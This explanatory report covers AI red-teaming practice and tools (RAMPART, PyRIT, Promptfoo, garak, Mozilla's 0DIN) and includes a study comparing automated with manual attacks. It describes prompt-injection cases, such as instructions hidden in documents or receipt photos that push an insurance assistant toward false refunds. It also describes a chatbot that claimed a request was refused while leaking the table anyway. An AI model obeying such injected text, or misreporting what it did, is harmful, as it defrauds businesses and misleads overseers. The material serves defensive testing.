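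In the classic version of Foundry, the agent covers hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content in text only. Microsoft (2025) later added a public preview of tests for AI agents, including tests for prompt injection and privacy leaks. Microsoft doesn't recommend its previews for production work.

The classic version's simulated tools can only retrieve made-up data. They can't imitate a payment system, so the agent couldn't test whether the insurer's refund check works. Microsoft also warns that the AI judges can produce false alarms, and recommends reviewing the results before acting on them. It suggests the scorecard can help a team decide whether a system is ready to deploy, but a perfect score on violent content would not measure the insurer's risk of false refunds.

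### Setting a release threshold

An AI system may resist an attack twice and fail the third time, so a single test result is a poor basis for a release decision. RAMPART lets engineers repeat a test and set a minimum share of safe runs, which is 80% in Microsoft's example.

That threshold might be acceptable for an assistant that is sometimes too informal. For refunds it is far too low, because an attacker with a 20% chance per attempt has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The threshold should depend on how much damage one failure could do.

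The number of runs matters too. If the insurer runs a test ten times and requires eight safe results, a system with the original flaw, which worked 40% of the time, would still pass about 17% of the time. With 50 runs and the same 80% rule, it would pass only about 0.2% of the time.

The insurer should set separate limits for the false refunds the assistant attempts and those the payment software allows. The payment check should block every false refund, so a single false payment should stop the release. The assistant's attempts will vary, and the insurer can tolerate some of them because the check should block the refunds.

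Suppose the company wants to be confident that hidden instructions make the assistant attempt a refund less than 5% of the time. In 300 independent tests, it could allow at most eight refund attempts. If the true rate were 5%, there would be 15 on average, and the chance of seeing eight or fewer would be less than 5%. This rule is strict, and an assistant with a true rate of 2% would still fail about 15% of the time. A larger test would reduce these unnecessary failures but take longer.

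The team should correct for the judge's false alarms before it sets the limit, since a judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe replies would almost always block a release with a 1% limit.

Engineers can get around a threshold by rerunning a failed test until it passes. Under the ten-run rule, three tries would raise the original flaw's chance of passing from 17% to 42%. The insurer should add the rerun's results to the original results instead of replacing them.

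### Who may override a failed test?

Microsoft's announcement of RAMPART explains how a failed test can block a change, but not who is allowed to override the block. Companies need to decide this before a test first fails, because when one does, someone will already be waiting to launch.

An engineer who can delete a test, reduce the number of runs or lower the threshold can override a failure without asking anyone. The security team should have to approve such changes. The product manager could override minor failures, such as an overly informal reply. If the failure involves money or private data, the manager who settles other disputes between the product and security teams should decide.

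The manager should record the reason for the exception, any temporary protection, and an expiry date. For example, the insurer could launch on time but have an employee approve every refund for two weeks while the engineers fix the check. If the manager keeps renewing the same exception, the insurer has in effect abandoned its threshold, and should either repair the assistant or openly lower the threshold.

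### Does automation find more than people do?

Automation saves time. When it released PyRIT in February 2024, Microsoft described an exercise on one of its Copilot assistants. Testers picked a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and used PyRIT to score the replies, within hours instead of weeks. The example doesn't include how many failures they found or how accurate the scores were, so it doesn't show whether PyRIT also made the work better. Microsoft said PyRIT was no replacement for manual red teaming.

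*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares how often attacks by people and by software succeeded. It covers 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free site where players try to make AI systems reveal a hidden code. The data span about 13 months, ending in March 2025.

The researchers had to infer who had used automation. They looked at the speed, number and regularity of each player's requests, then had two AI models examine the likely cases. Players who used any automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6% for those who worked manually. The automated group included 347 player-challenge pairs. Players succeeded in 76.9% of the 160 pairs where they relied entirely on automation, and in 63.1% of the 187 where they also worked by hand.

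Two examples show the strengths of automated and manual attacks. In one challenge, an automated attack tried to get a chatbot to reveal a database table called "concessions". After 613 failures, it sent a request for "confessions" instead, and the chatbot replied that the request was not permitted but listed the table's contents anyway. A person would probably have given up long before that. In another challenge, a player got the secret code in 12 requests by asking for a riddle about it and telling the chatbot to write only the answer.

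The comparison is not entirely fair. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones averaged 8, so much of the advantage may come from persistence. The sorting method widened this gap by initially labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. A player who gave up after three tries therefore counted against the manual method. Players also chose their own methods, and those who could program an attack may have been more skilled or more determined. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in that players had more reason to automate the harder challenges.

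They also report that successful manual attacks were faster than automated ones, but their figures are inconsistent. The median times were 1.5 minutes for manual attacks and 11.6 minutes for automated ones. That is a ratio of nearly 8, but the paper gives 5.2. All seven authors worked at Dreadnode, which built Crucible and offers an AI agent for red teaming, so the company benefits if customers believe in automated red teaming.

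The study is good evidence that a few manual attempts can miss weaknesses that hundreds of automated ones would find. It doesn't show that software would do better than an equally skilled person who made as many attempts. It also covers only challenges with a hidden code, where nobody had to decide whether a reply was harmful.

### What still needs people

People still have to think of new kinds of attack. Software can produce a thousand versions of a hidden instruction in a broker's document, but somebody has to notice that customers can also upload photographs of receipts, and that the assistant reads the text in them. Once a tester has shown that an instruction hidden in a photograph works, the tools can repeat and vary it. Mulla and colleagues recommend this division of work, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also favours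 combining automation with human oversight.

People also have to judge harm when no simple rule applies, as with a vague answer about flood damage. A claims specialist could write criteria for an automated judge but would still have to read the difficult cases.

Knowledge of the business matters before testing starts. Microsoft believes the most expensive safety failures usually come from design decisions that nobody questioned early enough, and it released Clarity alongside RAMPART to help teams question them sooner. Clarity prompts a team to describe the problem it wants to solve, uses several AI models to look for possible failures, and saves the team's decisions and reasons in files next to the code. It can also flag when a later change may have made an old analysis obsolete. But someone at the insurer still has to tell it that brokers often share a login or that refunds triple after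 a storm.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the push to automate red teaming with the earlier automation of content moderation, and argues that automation should protect people's expertise as well as their wellbeing. A company that cuts its red team because PyRIT speeds up the work may have nobody left who can invent an attack or recognise a bad verdict. The insurer would do better to spend some of the saved time reading conversations that the judge passed and letting its claims staff try to mislead the assistant themselves.

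## Who controls the open-source tools, and why does it matter?

A company that puts an open-source tool in its build pipeline depends on the tool's maintainers. They choose which attacks to add, which judge to use by default and which models the tool can connect to, so they influence what many security teams test.

The table lists the owners of six tools. The release dates come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which took them from the code-hosting site GitHub on 9 November 2026. That source doesn't cover Mozilla's scanner.

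| Tool | Owner | Licence | Latest release in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 1.1.0, 4 September |
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 0.17.1, 16 October |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | 0.125.1, 25 October |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | 0.3.288, 7 November |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | Apache 2.0 | 4.6.9, 5 November |
| 0DIN Scanner | Mozilla | Apache 2.0 | — |

AI-Infra-Guard attacks AI agents and looks for known flaws in the software around them, like the outdated video component that Microsoft's red team found. Its owner, Tencent, develops AI models, as do Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. So four of the six tools can test their owners' models.

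### What an open licence protects

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences are permissive. Anyone may read the code, run it, change it and sell a product built on it, as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices. They don't have to publish their changes.

The right to inspect and change the code has already helped users. Erez and colleagues could measure how often garak's judges were wrong because they could replace the judges and keep everything else the same. With a closed product, they would have had to accept the vendor's verdicts or persuade the vendor to cooperate.

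The right to copy the code protects users if the owner loses interest. OpenAI could release the next version of Promptfoo under a stricter licence, but anyone could continue developing the last open version as a separate project, called a fork.

Customers of OpenAI's Evals platform had no such protection. The platform ran on OpenAI's own servers, so the company could switch it off, which it can't do to a copy of garak on someone's laptop. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it was winding the platform down, and scheduled the shutdown for 30 November. In its migration guide, OpenAI explains how to rebuild tests by hand in Promptfoo and warns customers to check any rebuilt AI judge before relying on it.

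But a licence doesn't oblige anyone to maintain the software. When Agent Security Index checked, nobody had changed the code of FuzzyAI, another open-source tool, since February. An unmaintained attack tool loses value quickly because developers keep training their models to resist known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated commonly used robustness tests, so those tests can no longer show much improvement.

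Anyone who forks a tool also has to build a reputation for the new version and find people to maintain it. Microsoft lets people modify PyRIT but forbids them to use its trademarks in a way that suggests Microsoft sponsors the modified version. Promptfoo had 23 employees when OpenAI agreed to buy it, and volunteers would struggle to replace them.

### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, they write that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool by March 2026 and 130,000 were using it each month. Techzine reports that the company had raised $23.6 million from investors.

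OpenAI announced on 9 March that it would buy Promptfoo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) notes that the terms were not public. OpenAI wanted to use Promptfoo's technology to make automated red teaming a built-in feature of Frontier, its platform for building and managing AI agents.

Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised more than its buyer, OpenAI, did. OpenAI (2026) said it would continue building the open-source project, but didn't mention the licence or support for rival models in its announcement. The founders said Promptfoo would stay open source and work with a diverse range of providers. On the discussion site Hacker News, D'Angelo also promised to keep the same licence, review outside contributions and continue publishing new versions. These promises aren't contracts with users, and the founders now work for OpenAI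 and could leave.

OpenAI has kept the promises so far. Promptfoo was still under the MIT licence after the deal. According to the software directory AppSec Santa, later releases added support for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Engineers were still changing the code in November.

OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep maintaining Promptfoo, since it now sends former Evals customers there. That doesn't guarantee it will treat people who use other developers' models equally. One Hacker News user worried that OpenAI would build testing into its own models and platform, while teams using Claude, Gemini or local models lost an independent tool. After eight months of releases, Promptfoo still supports those teams, but it's unclear whether OpenAI will give them its best new features.

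### What the free version leaves out

Free users can make 10,000 probes a month, according to Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*. Unlike garak, Promptfoo uses "probe" to mean a single request to the system under test, so a ten-turn conversation counts as ten probes.

The limit is generous for a small team. The insurer could run its earlier 600-request plan 16 times a month. If one of the plan's two strategies used ten-turn conversations instead, each run would take 2,400 requests, and the insurer could do only four runs a month. A comparison large enough to confirm the small improvement in Kaur's example would use about three-quarters of the monthly allowance.

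Promptfoo justifies the limit by saying that some plugins need its models to write and grade the tests. That only partly explains it, because in January 2026 the limit also applied to users who ran the models themselves, according to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*. OpenAI didn't introduce the limit, which was already in place before the purchase.

The dependence on Promptfoo's servers matters more than the limit. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins. Nearly three-quarters of them use remote models in the free version, including those that test for hidden instructions in documents and for discrimination in insurance coverage. The MIT licence lets anyone copy the program that requests attacks from Promptfoo's servers, but a fork would need its own service to generate them.

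Unless the user supplies another model, the servers also receive a description of the application being tested, the attacking prompts, the replies and the grading criteria, according to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*. The command that plants hidden instructions in documents sends the complete documents even if the user has supplied a key for another service. The insurer should therefore use invented policies and customers for these tests.

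Users can reduce what they send by choosing their own models and avoiding the plugins that require Promptfoo's servers. For complete isolation, Promptfoo recommends its paid on-premise version. The insurer could instead run garak or PyRIT with a model on its own computers, but its staff would have to do more of the setup.

### From bug bounty to public probe

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also combines free software with a paid service. Its AI security team, 0DIN, runs a bug bounty for new ways to manipulate AI systems. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announces a free scanner that makes some of the bounty's results available to everyone.

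Mozilla's scanner uses NVIDIA's garak and adds a graphical interface, scheduled scans, comparisons between models and reports for managers. Mozilla didn't have to write a new scanning engine, because garak's licence allows anyone to build on it.

Suppose a researcher finds a wording that gets several chatbots to answer a forbidden question. The researcher submits it to 0DIN and earns a bounty. Mozilla turns the technique into a probe that a security team can run repeatedly. Companies that pay for the Enterprise edition can use the probe before the technique becomes public, and Mozilla may add it to the free scanner after disclosure.

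The free scanner launched with 179 community probes and six from the bounty programme. Paying customers also get nearly 500 probes for techniques that Mozilla has not yet disclosed. A company that relies on the free version will learn about many attacks later than one that pays.

This arrangement is defensible because Mozilla has to pay researchers somehow, and a delay gives AI developers time to repair their models before everyone learns the attack. But selling early access gives Mozilla a reason to make the delay longer than a repair requires, and its announcement sets no deadline for making a probe public. Mozilla could adopt a limit like the 30 business days in the EU's Code of Practice, with exceptions for especially dangerous attacks.

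Mozilla should also vet its customers carefully, because a probe that exposes a weakness in the insurer's own assistant may work just as well against another company's.

### When a model developer owns the test

A biased test could make OpenAI's models look safer than their rivals. In *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, the investment research firm Sacra expects companies that use several developers' models to prefer a testing vendor with no apparent reason to favour one of them.

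The easiest way for OpenAI to favour itself would be to leave attacks out of Promptfoo. If its staff knew of one that worked especially well on GPT models, they could choose not to add it, and nobody reading the code would notice. A biased judge would be easier to detect. Suppose an OpenAI model and a rival each fail in 50 of 500 attempts, and the judge catches 45 of the rival's failures but only 35 of OpenAI's. The tool would report a failure rate of 9% for the rival and 7% for OpenAI, although both failed 10% of the time. This could happen without dishonesty if engineers had checked the judge mostly on replies from their own company's models.

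There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done either. Other developers have similar conflicts. Microsoft, for example, develops both PyRIT and models that compete with OpenAI's. A model developer can also bring expertise and money to a tool. Webster and D'Angelo said joining OpenAI would give them more resources and access to its research.

The conflict matters more when the insurer is choosing a supplier than when it is testing a finished assistant. In testing an assistant, the insurer mostly wants to know whether a particular attack produces a false refund, and it can check the payment records. But a small bias could change which model it buys, so when choosing a supplier it should run the same attacks on both models, have staff read a sample of the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and repeat the comparison with a tool from another owner.

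OpenAI could also learn about its rivals' weaknesses. If a company tests an assistant built on Claude and uses Promptfoo's servers to grade the replies, Promptfoo, which OpenAI owns, receives examples of attacks that worked on an Anthropic model. OpenAI could use these to improve its own defences or sell against Anthropic. It should promise not to use the data for competitive purposes and let an outside auditor check that it keeps the promise.

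### Do published attacks help attackers?

Anyone who publishes an attack to help defenders also makes it available to criminals. A novice with a collection of proven attacks, like the one from the 2025 contest, could do much more damage than a novice who had to invent each attack.

On the other side, many attacks are already public. One of Promptfoo's datasets comes from a collection of jailbreaks that anyone can read on GitHub. An attacker needs only one method that works, so someone who already has a good jailbreak gains little from another hundred. A defender has to know about every working method, and each new jailbreak could show the insurer a separate weakness. Mozilla argues that keeping its tools private would make 0DIN only "marginally stronger while leaving the broader internet weaker".

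Mozilla's argument is convincing for jailbreaks that developers have already had time to block. It is weaker when a fix can't reach everyone. A developer can update a hosted model for every customer at once, but it can't retrain the copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Published prompt injections may also keep working for a long time, since nobody knows how to eliminate the weakness they exploit.

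A system that invents new attacks is more dangerous than a list of old ones, because it can still invent others after its known attacks are blocked. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models, partly to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-Red because it worked too well.

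That is a reasonable decision, but it means outsiders cannot check how thoroughly GPT-Red tests OpenAI's models, and companies that use other models do not benefit from it directly. OpenAI could let vetted testers such as AISI use GPT-Red under supervision. It could also add the attacks GPT-Red finds to the free version of Promptfoo once it has fixed its own models and warned other developers. Attacks that would help someone build a weapon should stay private.
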